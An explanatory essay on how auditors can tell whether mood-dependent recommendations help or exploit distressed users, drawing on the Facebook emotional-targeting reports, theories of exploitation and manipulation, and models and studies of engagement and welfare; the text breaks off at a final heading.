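# Telling legitimate responsiveness from exploitation in mood-dependent recommendations

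## What is a mood-dependent recommendation, and how does one arise?

A recommender system is software that selects which items a person sees, such as the next video, the products on a shop's front page, or the advertisement between two posts. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, defines the term broadly to include any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information to its users or rank it, including in search results, as Meßmer and Degeling (2023) explain in *Auditing Recommender Systems*. A recommendation is mood-dependent if the person would have received a different one in a different emotional state, with all other circumstances the same. Some of these differences are welcome, as when somebody who searches for ways to end their life gets the number of a helpline. Others look predatory, as when a shop times its countdown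 sale for when a customer feels worst. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines such a system from inside or outside the company, has to tell these apart, and most cases are less clear than these two examples.

### Recommendations as probabilities

A recommender seldom has one fixed answer for each person. The stock of items changes, advertisers bid against each other, and engineers add some randomness so that new items get a trial. It is therefore easiest to describe the system by its recommendation policy: the rule, usually learned from data, that gives each available item a probability of appearing to a given user at a given moment. Write

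$$p(i \mid u, c, m)$$

for the probability that user $u$ sees item $i$ in context $c$ (the device, the country, what is in stock) while in mood $m$. The policy is mood-dependent if a change in $m$ alone changes at least one of these probabilities. It is mood-blind if no such change makes any difference.

"Mood" is a loose word here. Hasan and Bunescu (2025), in *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*, follow the psychologist Klaus Scherer in separating emotions, which are brief, intense and about something specific, from moods, which are diffuse and last longer. Distress is a temporary state of marked negative emotion, not a lasting trait or a diagnosis. It can be an emotion that lasts ten minutes after an argument or a mood that lasts two weeks after a death.

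No system observes $m$. It receives signals $s$ and applies a rule $q(i \mid u, c, s)$ to them, and mood gets in because distressed people leave different traces from calm ones. Take the simplest case, a single signal that is either present or absent. Let $a$ be the probability that a distressed person produces the signal and $b$ the probability that a calm person does. For a fixed user and context,

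$$p(\text{offer} \mid \text{distressed}) - p(\text{offer} \mid \text{calm}) = \big[q(\text{offer} \mid \text{signal}) - q(\text{offer} \mid \text{no signal})\big]\,(a-b).$$

The gap is the product of how differently the system responds to the signal and how well the signal tracks distress. The formula does not require a data field called "mood", so deleting such a field does not make the policy mood-blind if other signals carry the same information. A poor signal, with $a$ close to $b$, gives a small gap on average, but it also means many calm people get the treatment that distress would have triggered.

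### Where the signals come from

People state some mood signals directly, as when a listener picks a playlist for sad evenings or a user tells a wellbeing app how they feel today. Other signals come from what people write and, in some systems, from the face, voice or body. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) lists all four among the inputs to emotion recognition. According to Hasan and Bunescu, mood-aware recommenders in the research literature rely on behaviour, context and a person's past interactions. These signals overlap with proxies that nobody labelled as emotional, such as searches at three in the morning or a selfie that its owner posts and then deletes.

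The design of an interface can also create a signal. In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, to its like button, and for a time its ranking formula gave an emoji five times the weight of a like. Meßmer and Degeling report that critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and that Facebook eventually reversed it. An angry click is a response to one post and is weak evidence of how someone feels the rest of the day. Still, Facebook's engineers had used an expression of feeling to rank posts, treating it simply as engagement and relying on no theory of emotion.

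Hasan and Bunescu warn that moods are hard to detect reliably in real time because they shift, depend on context and differ between users. Ifländer and colleagues add that the usual emotion categories are crude, with frustration, for instance, grouped under anger. These limits may matter less than expected for commercial purposes, because a system trained on purchases does not have to distinguish sadness from tiredness. It only needs a pattern in the data that tends to come before a purchase.

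### How a system trained on sales arrives there

A hypothetical app shows each user one recommended item per session. The item can be a limited-time offer with a countdown, an ordinary item like those the user normally browses, or calming or support content such as a breathing exercise or a helpline number. The app records the hour, recent searches and whether the user has just deleted a photo, but it doesn't store the user's mood. Its operator trains the recommender only on conversion, which is whatever action earns the operator money or serves as its target. In this app, that action is a purchase.

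1. At launch the system shows all three kinds of item more or less at random. It records the signals in each session, the item shown and whether the user bought anything.
2. From these records it estimates a conversion rate $r(i, s)$ for each kind of item under each pattern of signals.
3. Suppose that users who open the app late at night after deleting a photo buy the countdown offer more readily than the ordinary item, while with everyone else the ordinary item sells better. The estimates come to reflect this.
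4. The system moves probability towards whichever item has the highest estimate for the signals at hand. Late-night users with a deleted photo now get more offers.
5. Their sessions become the next round of training data. The estimate for offers grows firmer, because there are more offers to learn from. Calming content, which rarely ends in a purchase, fades from the slot for everybody, and so do the data that could have shown what it does for people.

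The supposition in step 3 is more demanding than it looks. If distressed users simply bought more of everything, by the same amount, the policy would not change. The quantity that matters is a difference between differences:

$$D = \big[r(\text{offer}, \text{signal}) - r(\text{ordinary}, \text{signal})\big] - \big[r(\text{offer}, \text{no signal}) - r(\text{ordinary}, \text{no signal})\big].$$

If $D$ is positive, a system that raises an item's odds smoothly with its estimated advantage will give offers better odds against ordinary items when the signal is present. If $D$ is negative, the signal will lower those odds, and distressed users will see fewer offers. For a system that always shows the single top-rated item, a positive $D$ is not enough to change the recommendation, because the offer must also rank first under one signal and not under the other. Whether distress makes $D$ positive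 is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between products.

The engineers in this example optimised the system for purchases. It learned from users' behaviour to sell to unhappy people, though nobody had decided that it should. Ifländer and colleagues argue more generally that emotional harm can emerge from optimisation in systems that nobody designed to engage with emotion. Their argument is conceptual, so it makes the mechanism credible, but finding out whether a particular platform has learned such a policy means checking that platform's feeds and records.

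Advertisers can add a second loop. Entrepreneur's *What Makes a Killer Meta Ad, According to Experts* (2026) describes how Meta has automated much of its ad targeting and quickly drops ads that perform poorly, so advertisers submit many variants and keep the winners. One advertiser, the maker of a dog-training app, compared an ad full of toilet-training tips with one that opened "Regretting bringing a puppy home?" The maker says the second ad raised the click-through rate by 400%. That figure measures clicks, not sales, and the comparison does not show who saw the ad or how they felt. But if Meta shows such an ad to the people who respond to it, the ad will tend to reach owners who regret getting their puppy, even if no one chose an audience by mood.

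The same process can also produce recommendations that comfort users. Suppose the operator rewards sessions that users, asked on a calmer day, are glad to have had, rather than purchases. If the breathing exercise does well by that measure after a deleted photo, the same five steps will fill the slot with breathing exercises. A commercial target can also produce comforting recommendations. An operator that earns money from viewing time will end up showing quiet videos to distressed users if those keep them watching, though it would just as readily show them gloomy videos if those kept them watching longer. Hasan and Bunescu give examples of helpful uses, such as recommending relaxing music after a stressful day or supportive communities to someone who is lonely. They also list as a benefit that matching products to a shopper's emotions may increase the intent to buy.

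### The Facebook document and the deleted selfies

The best-known dispute about real mood-dependent advertising began in 2017, when the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a 23-page internal Facebook document. Facebook confirmed that the document was genuine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). The document reportedly described how the company could use posts, pictures and other activity to work out when users as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure", and when they needed "a confidence boost". The data covered 1.9 million high-school pupils, 1.5 million tertiary students and 3 million young workers, according to the technology news site BetaNews, which relayed the report.

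Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that the article was misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that the data were anonymous, aggregated and never used to target ads. It conceded that the work had bypassed its research review process.

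In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at the company, went much further in testimony under oath to a Senate subcommittee (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She said that Facebook could identify when 13-to-17-year-olds felt worthless or like a failure and passed this on to advertisers. If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, she said, that counted as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. In written answers afterwards, she said the practice drew on posts written or deleted, photos, comments and private conversations, as well as financial and health data bought from brokers, and was widespread throughout her years there (Wynn-Williams, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*). Meta dismissed her testimony as "divorced from reality" (The Hill, *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests*).

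The 2017 document is real, and it is documented that Facebook studied young people's emotions and shared the research with an advertiser. Some evidence also suggests that the company was less confident in its denial privately than it was publicly. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, released text messages in which Joel Kaplan, then a Facebook vice president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or feeling. Its deputy privacy chief answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." An executive's inability to rule out such targeting is far from proof that it happened. Grassley and two other senators later wrote, in a letter quoted by Capitol Releases, that Meta had not questioned the accuracy of these records. In July 2026 he was still asking for a full response, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley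 Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

The selfie claim remains an allegation. Wynn-Williams worked on policy rather than advertising. She learned of the emotional targeting in 2017, when the company put her on the team handling the press fallout, as After Babel's *What Careless People Teaches Us About the Tech Lobby's Playbook* recounts from her memoir. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that a document she had supplied showed the advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. If he read it correctly, it supports the broader charge. Two exhibits cited in her written answers are weaker evidence. One is 2016 marketing research on how brands can "tap into emotions". The other is a patent application for inferring personality traits, such as emotional stability, rather than passing states. The application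 also does not show that anyone built the system.

Both sides argue mostly about what Facebook deliberately let advertisers do. Even if Facebook's denial is literally true, its system could still have learned to make mood-dependent recommendations, as the imaginary app does without a tool for targeting people by emotional state.

### Who can look, and at what

Answering such a question requires access, and auditors differ greatly in how much they have. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to assess their own risks and submit to independent audits. Meßmer and Degeling wrote their guide because the Act lacked concrete guidelines for either at the time. They worried about "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to legitimise its practices.

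| Who audits | What they can usually examine | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own staff | Code, live experiments and logged data: what the system showed to whom, with what probability, and what followed | Independence |
| Auditors whom the operator pays | Whatever documents, staff and data the engagement opens to them | Distance from the client |
| Regulators | What the law lets them demand | Day-to-day knowledge of the system, and so of what to ask for |
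| Outside researchers | What simulated users receive, feeds that volunteers share, surveys | The probabilities behind the feed, and records of what users did next |

A simulated user is an automated account or model that behaves like a person so that an auditor can record what appears on its screen. The researcher can control its signals exactly, but it has no feelings or money for a recommendation to affect. The platform's operator has logs of real people and their purchases, but only indirect evidence of how they felt. Meßmer and Degeling also stress that a platform runs many algorithms. In the imaginary app, a safety rule might insert the helpline while a separate advertising system places the countdown offer, and an outsider would see only the combined result.

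Suppose one of these auditors measures the gap. In one version of the app, deleting a photo late at night raises the probability of a countdown offer. In another, it raises the probability of a breathing exercise by the same amount. The two policies are equally mood-dependent, but the auditor cannot tell from the probabilities alone whom either policy benefits. The auditor still needs a way to determine when a difference in treatment serves the person who receives it and when it exploits them.

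## When does treating a distressed user differently count as exploitation?

An audit needs the moral sense of "exploitation", which is taking unfair advantage of people by using some vulnerability of theirs for one's own benefit. The word also has an innocent sense, as when a chess player exploits a hole in the opponent's defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), most philosophers agree that the advantage must be unfair and that the exploiter must gain something, but they disagree about what makes an advantage unfair. In *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson disputes even the common view that unfairness is what makes exploitation wrong. The imaginary shopping app is a good test of these accounts because it shows a countdown offer when somebody has just deleted a photo late at night.

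### Unfair terms

An exploitative deal can leave both sides better off than no deal. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer stressed this point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves her from dying of thirst, but she pays far more than the normal price. The seller's share of the gains doesn't explain why the deal is exploitative. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets about 99.9% of the gains, so by that measure she would be exploiting the seller.

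Wertheimer instead compared the actual price with a hypothetical one, the price in a competitive market where neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's decision-making or circumstances. Call that fair price $p^*$, the actual price $p$, and the most the buyer would pay $v$. The buyer gains $v-p$ compared with no deal and loses $p-p^*$ compared with a fair deal. So long as the seller profits too, a deal is both mutually beneficial and exploitative when

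$$p^* < p < v.$$

Suppose the app sells a blanket whose fair price is £20 and charges £35 to users who have just deleted a photo. A user who would pay up to £50 gains £15 by buying but pays £15 more than the fair price. An auditor could detect this by comparing what distressed and calm users pay for the same item.

If the countdown offer costs everybody £20, however, the comparison shows no difference in price. Distress can instead change $v$. Suppose the blanket is worth £12 to a user on an ordinary day and £30 to her at midnight, after she has deleted the photo. She gains £10 by her midnight valuation but loses £8 by her ordinary one. Whether the deal is mutually beneficial or simply harmful depends on which valuation counts, which is a question about welfare. Wertheimer's reference to the other side's decision-making covers this case in spirit, but his price comparison misses it because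 the problem is that the sale happened at all, not its terms.

### What a seller owes to somebody vulnerable

Robert Goodin's account covers such cases. He wrote that exploitation is "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", and that it breaches a duty to protect the vulnerable, however they became vulnerable. By this standard, the app's operator should stop pressing for a sale, even at £20, once it has reason to think a user is distressed. The auditor would examine what the operator could have inferred about the user, and whether sales pressure rose or fell as the signs of distress grew stronger. A mood-blind app could also fail this test if its operator knows which users are distressed and keeps pressing them as hard as everyone else.

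Richard Arneson objects that people profit from one another's weaknesses all the time without doing anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his objection with the example of a sandwich seller, who profits from a customer's hunger and does no wrong unless the price is unfair. Florists, similarly, do much of their business with the bereaved. So Goodin's case against the app depends on whether its operator owes users anything beyond honest dealing at a fair price.

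Some legal scholars argue that platforms owe their users more than a shop owes its customers. Jack Balkin proposed treating online platforms as "information fiduciaries", with duties resembling those that doctors and lawyers owe their clients, because users must trust platforms with information and can't see how it is used. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue for a duty of loyalty, under which a company may not use people's data or design its service against the interests of those who trusted it. A therapist who timed the sale of scented candles to follow a patient's worst sessions would break such a duty even if the candles were cheap. The therapist differs from a shop even without a theory of loyalty, because a shop is openly there to sell, and customers may trust it for little more than working products and honest prices. An auditor would trace where each mood signal came from and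 whose interests its use served.

Allen Wood, in *Exploitation* (1995), defined exploiting people as making use of them or their capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Exploitation in this sense is not wrong by definition, though he thought we usually condemn it because it is shameful to do and degrading to undergo. An auditor applying his definition would look for revenue that depends on users' weakness, such as countdown sales that succeed only because the buyer is distressed. If the auditor finds such sales, the app has exploited its users in Wood's sense, but showing that this was wrong requires a further argument.

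### Influence that the user cannot see

A separate argument concerns how the offer influences the user. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's judgement, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases they know what is happening. People who have been manipulated often cannot say why they acted as they did. The paper describes manipulative practices as hidden, exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, and targeted at individuals. Strictly, only the hiding is necessary, but close targeting makes a practice more effective and more worrying.

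A user who gets a countdown offer can see the clock but not that deleting a photo triggered the offer. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber notified drivers who tried to log off that they were, for instance, $10 short of an earnings goal. They judge these messages not to be manipulative, since drivers can tell what they are for, but would worry if Uber secretly timed them to when a driver's bills came due. If Facebook did what the 2017 reports about insecure teenagers described, they consider that manipulative "beyond any doubt".

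The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that nobody can say clearly how much an operator must reveal before its influence stops being hidden. A government that prints gruesome pictures on cigarette packets does not also explain the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues reply that people can make decisions competently without knowing every cause, so long as their ordinary assumptions hold. Smokers correctly guess that the pictures are there to put them off smoking. They would feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers. For the app, an auditor could ask users why they think an item appeared and compare their answers with the true reason. The influence is hidden if, for example, a user assumes that the offer reflects her browsing history when it was based on her mood.

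This definition also counts some kind acts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who know that you want to drink less and worry about your weight, and who post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. The friends have manipulated you, even though you agree with their aim. A breathing exercise that appears without explanation after a user deletes a photo might be manipulative for the same reason. Exploitation can also happen openly. If the app announced "You seem upset, so this blanket now costs double", it would hide nothing, but a user who needed the blanket that night might still pay.

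### Price discrimination, paternalism and neglect

Charging people different prices is not in itself exploitation. Cinemas sell cheaper tickets to students, and few people complain. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, where the market price was high for everyone. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100, because the price is high only on account of the captain's own emergency. A late-night discount is price discrimination in the user's favour, but a surcharge triggered by a deleted photo is like the anchor price because it depends on that user's own distress.

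Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Suppose the app hides all offers from a tearful user, and so she misses the concert tickets she had been planning for weeks to buy. The operator loses a sale, so it has not exploited her, but she can still complain that it overruled her.

Neglect is a failure to help. If a user searches for ways to end their life and the app keeps recommending socks, the operator gains nothing from the user's state but may still be seriously at fault. Some exploitation can seem no worse than neglect. If an app may ignore a customer altogether, then selling her an overpriced blanket that she is glad to have cannot be worse, according to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. The claim applies only where the seller has a right not to deal with the person, both sides consent and gain, and nobody else is harmed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia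 of Philosophy, most theorists of exploitation doubt it. Even someone who accepts it can conclude that ignoring people is worse than we thought, rather than that exploiting them is better.

The puzzle matters for audits in two ways. A mood-blind policy is a useful comparison, but it does not define acceptable treatment because it may neglect people. Removing an exploitative offer can also hurt the person the removal was meant to protect. Wood warned that a ban may leave vulnerable people with something worse than exploitation, because their underlying need remains. For example, if a grieving user needs a dark suit by Friday and only the app's overpriced one will arrive in time, hiding it would leave her without one.

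### Can a learned policy exploit anyone?

Nobody at the hypothetical app decided to sell to unhappy people. The recommender has no goals of its own and keeps none of the money, so if anyone exploits the user, it is the operator. The dispute is over whether exploitation requires the operator to have intended it.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires intent. They argue that we all know unnoticed causes shape our choices, but that discovering somebody has deliberately interfered undermines our sense of authorship. Because intentions are hard to prove, they judge manipulative practices by a looser standard, which is whether a reasonable person should expect the strategy to result in manipulation. Ferguson makes a similar allowance for exploitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that one party exploits another if it gains unfairly from them and believes,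 or should have believed, that the gain wrongs them. The "should have believed" condition covers slaveholders who sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races but negligently ignored the evidence they had against it.

Under Ferguson's condition, an operator's guilt depends on timing. At launch, the app's operator may have no particular reason to suspect that offers will cluster after users delete photos. Once complaints or an auditor's figures show that they do, it can no longer plead ignorance. An operator that trains its system on purchases and never checks for such patterns may be negligent before then, since researchers have publicly described the danger.

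One could also judge a policy by its effects, regardless of intent, and there are good reasons to do so. The user who ends up £8 worse off loses that money whether or not anyone planned it. Outsiders rarely see evidence of intent because it sits inside the company, and a rule that punishes only deliberate exploitation gives the company a reason not to check whether its policies exploit users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that American society may have exploited women unintentionally when it shut them out of law and medicine and so gained a supply of highly qualified schoolteachers.

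The objection is that this turns every bad outcome into a wrong. Somebody who buys a guitar at midnight and never learns to play it has wasted money, but the shop has not necessarily exploited him. Ferguson raises a version of this objection to theories that equate exploitation with unfair deals. He argues that, on leading theories of fairness, unfair deals are everywhere, and often neither side can tell who got too much. If all of them count as exploitation, calling someone an exploiter no longer singles them out for blame.

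I think this refutes the view that any loss to the user is enough for exploitation, but not the narrower view that the operator must gain through the user's impaired judgement. An audit can report that a policy produces such gains and leave a regulator or court to decide what the operator knew. This departs from Ferguson's definition, which makes blame part of exploitation, but it limits the auditor to questions that records and experiments can help answer.

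### Vulnerability inside the model

Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) argue in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* that exploitation can arise by accident. They call people vulnerable if lasting or momentary psychological characteristics make it particularly hard for them to choose autonomously and fully aware of the consequences. Such a state can become linked to whatever the system maximises, as late-night distress did to sales in the imaginary app. Their main example is a depressed user who lingers over hopeless posts and therefore gets more of them. The same process gives a taco lover better and better taco recipes. They also pair sadness with compensatory shopping, and weak impulse control with in-game purchases.

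Even without a data field for mood, a model can form a latent representation, meaning a pattern in its internal numbers that corresponds to the state, if the data hold enough information. Strümke and colleagues start their proposed checks there, with a result called the data processing inequality. If $m$ is the user's mood, $s$ the signals that the system receives and $i$ the item it shows, and mood can affect the item only through the signals, then for a fixed user and context

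$$I(m;i)\le I(m;s),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing cannot add information about mood. If the signals reveal none, the policy must be mood-blind. If they reveal some, the policy may or may not use it.

In Strümke and colleagues' remaining checks, the auditor compares the model's output for people with and without a known vulnerability, or compares it with the output of a second model trained to detect that vulnerability. The auditor can also test whether the model's internal activity separates the two groups, and whether its predictions depend heavily on features that a psychologist associates with the vulnerability. They suggest that a shopping model is likely to exploit weak impulse control if it marks people with that trait as potential buyers significantly more often than people without it.

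That inference is too quick, because such people may just buy more, and the model may have predicted this accurately without anyone having acted on the prediction. A model that directed the same people to a spending limit would need the same information. Finding a vulnerability in a network's internal activity also doesn't prove that the network's recommendations depend on it. The checks can show an auditor where to look for exploitation, but cannot by themselves distinguish it from help. They are also untested, because suitable data do not exist. Strümke and colleagues consider a dataset of real people labelled by vulnerability too risky to create, and suggest exploring synthetic data instead.

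In *Vulnerable by Design*, Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues argue that a recommender's design can make anyone vulnerable, and they object to treating vulnerability as a trait of the user. Digital laws and policies mostly do this by listing protected characteristics such as age and disability, which suggests that the system is fine and certain people are unusually fragile. The authors draw on the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who regards vulnerability as part of the human condition. They still want extra protection for groups at particular risk, which answers the worry that the label would be useless if it applied to everyone.

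Suppose the app spends an hour showing a user flawless faces, she deletes her selfie, and the countdown offer arrives. An auditor who compares only what distressed and calm users see will miss the app's part in making her distressed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists inducing an emotional state that makes an act seem more appropriate than it is as an example of a manipulative tactic. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, so he would not call an operator exploitative for merely profiting from a user's bad luck, but he might if it had wrongfully caused her distress. Whether recommenders often cause such distress is a separate question. Nyhan and colleagues offer a conceptual argument, and one of the studies they cite links body dissatisfaction to time spent on comparisons online. That link is a correlation, and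 unhappy people may compare themselves more.

### Criteria that an audit could apply

No single account covers every case, but together they suggest four questions that an auditor can put to a mood-dependent policy.

1. Who gains, and compared with what? The auditor needs the operator's extra revenue and the user's gain or loss on marginal purchases, those that happen under this policy and would not have happened under the comparison policy. Wertheimer would add the gap between the price paid and a fair one. A gain for the operator is necessary for exploitation but proves little, since shops gain from nearly everything they sell.

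2. Does the effect run through impaired judgement? Distress can change what people need as well as how well they choose, and a widow who buys a dark suit may be choosing perfectly well. One sign of impairment would be extra sales that vanish when the app removes the clock or lets buyers confirm the next day. Wood's account and the definition of vulnerability in Strümke and colleagues both make this question central.

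3. Would the user endorse the treatment if told the reason for it? This follows from the view of manipulation as hidden influence. An auditor could explain the reason to some users and see whether they still want the item, or ask them on a calmer day. The second method comes closer to their considered preference, meaning what they endorse on calm and informed reflection. Users may find a helpline intrusive and still approve of the rule that showed it to them.

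4. Would the operator do it without the profit? Goodin's duty of protection and the duty of loyalty both point here. The auditor can check whether the operator keeps a supportive feature after its own tests show that the feature costs money, and whether it drops a lucrative one after learning that it hurts people. A "no" should count as a warning and not as a verdict. An operator that shows quiet videos to distressed users only because they watch for longer may still be giving them what they would choose on a better day.

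## By whose standard is the user better or worse off?

The user who bought the £20 blanket at midnight gained £10 by her midnight valuation but lost £8 by her ordinary one. An auditor therefore needs a standard of welfare to judge whether the app served her. The four serious candidates are the choice she makes in the moment, her considered preference, how she feels over time, and an objective list of goods such as health, solvency and relationships.

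### One purchase, four verdicts

A few more facts help to distinguish them. The user is deep in her overdraft and sleeping badly. She buys the blanket, and it comforts her on most evenings for a month. On Sunday afternoon, rested and in a better mood, she thinks she would rather have kept the £20.

If her choice in the moment is the standard, she is better off, because she bought the blanket when she could have closed the app. Economists call this revealed preference, the idea that what people do shows what they want. An auditor can apply this standard using only sales records, without second-guessing anyone. But nearly every sale then counts as a benefit to the buyer, so an operator that trains its recommender on purchases would pass the audit by selling more.

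Her considered preference is what she thinks on Sunday, and by that standard she is £8 worse off. The auditor still defers to her judgment, but no longer to the one she made when the app reached her. Sales records do not contain considered preferences, so somebody has to ask her or infer them, and her regret on Sunday is imperfect evidence.

Felt wellbeing can point the other way. If $f_t$ is how good she feels on day $t$, the purchase helps her when

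$$\sum_t \big[f_t(\text{blanket}) - f_t(\text{no blanket})\big] > 0.$$

A month of slightly better evenings and few thoughts about the money makes the sum positive, so the purchase has made her happier even though she disapproves of it. The economist Douglas Bernheim finds it intuitively appealing to equate welfare with wellbeing but sees serious conceptual difficulties in measuring wellbeing directly. One difficulty is that the formula treats an hour of deep relief as interchangeable with some number of weeks of faint cheer, and she may not see them that way. Any later measurement of her wellbeing also needs a comparison, because nobody observes the month in which she didn't buy the blanket.

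An objective list contains things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The closest thing to one for recommenders is in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), which merges four earlier compilations with the results of a workshop of researchers, companies and civil-society groups. The list includes physical and mental health, connection, community, safety and privacy. Stray, Halevy and colleagues do not claim it is complete or universal, and nearly all the workshop's participants were based in the United States. It has no separate entry for a user's finances, so an auditor of a shopping app would have to add one. It also includes control and agency, so even this list takes some account of a user's own wishes.

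| Standard | Is she better off with the blanket? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choice in the moment | Yes, by £10 | She closes the app without buying |
| Considered preference | No, she loses £8 | On reflection, she values the blanket at more than £20 |
| Felt wellbeing over time | Yes, slightly | She lies awake worrying about her overdraft |
| Objective list | Unclear, since she sleeps better but owes more | She has savings, so that only the better sleep matters |

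An operator could report results by whichever standard makes its policy look best, so the auditor should choose a standard, or an order of priority among several, before seeing any results.

### Scrolling for longer than one wants

Most recommenders use choice in the moment as their default standard, because engineers train them on behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically how this can go wrong even for a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy. They compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

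In their model, a user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, decides whether to open the app at all, and knows that system 1 may keep her there. Items then arrive one at a time, under these rules:

- While system 2 still wants more, an item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. Viewing any item costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
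- After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- Each item appeals to system 1 with probability $p$, which the paper calls the content's "moreishness". When that happens, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

The user wants to see $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that she overstays by $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. If she opens the app, her expected session length $T$ and welfare $S$, as system 2 judges it, are

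$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

She stays away if $E[S]$ would be negative. Suppose $W=1$, $\bar v=3$ and $q=0.5$, and the platform makes its content increasingly moreish.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

Engagement triples while the user's welfare falls to zero, and then she abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero welfare, which means she is no better off than if she had never opened the app.

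A platform that maximises engagement also comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreish items are also better, some extra moreishness can benefit the user. Kleinberg and colleagues find two ways in which the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best content available. It can be more moreish, or it can hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

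The model does not include mood, but it is easy to add. Suppose a calm user has $p=0.5$ and $q=0.5$, so she views three items, for a welfare of 3. If distress makes her easier to hook and raises $p$ to 0.75, she views five items and her welfare drops to 1. If distress instead makes her want company for longer and raises $q$ to 0.75, she also views five items, but her welfare rises to 7. An operator that finds distressed users watching quiet videos for longer cannot tell from session lengths which has happened. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks into the feed. People who still want more will carry on after a break, while those who merely could not stop will tend to leave.

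The model concerns scrolling, not shopping. Kleinberg and colleagues state openly that they treat the preferences of system 2, the reflective self, as the person's actual ones, and the model does not show that this is right. Someone who thinks impulsive preferences also carry useful information about what is good for a person will read the welfare column differently.

### What Twitter users felt and said they wanted

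Real feeds depart from what users say they want, though by less than the model might suggest. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and reported how angry, sad, anxious and happy each one made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

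The researchers had expected the engagement-ranked tweets to leave users happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms keep the rankings that bring people back. Instead, users felt all four emotions more strongly than with the chronological tweets: anger by 0.27 standard deviations, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. Users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the political ones less (0.18 lower). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

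Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. These tweets had made people happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement-ranked ones had. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

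Nobody scrolled through this simulated feed. The same people judged, in one sitting, how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it, so the tweets they chose were unlikely to please them less. We can't tell from this result how they would feel after a week of such a feed. The researchers also collected no advertisements and did not specifically look for distressed users. The experiment does show that a ranking can hold people's attention with political tweets they would rather not see. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), and they likewise regard engagement as at best an indirect proxy for users' stated values.

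People may state a preference without having thought it over. Participants answered just after reading each tweet, when they may still have been angry about it. A sad user who taps "yes, show me more like this" has also stated a preference, and the auditor has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Which choices should count?

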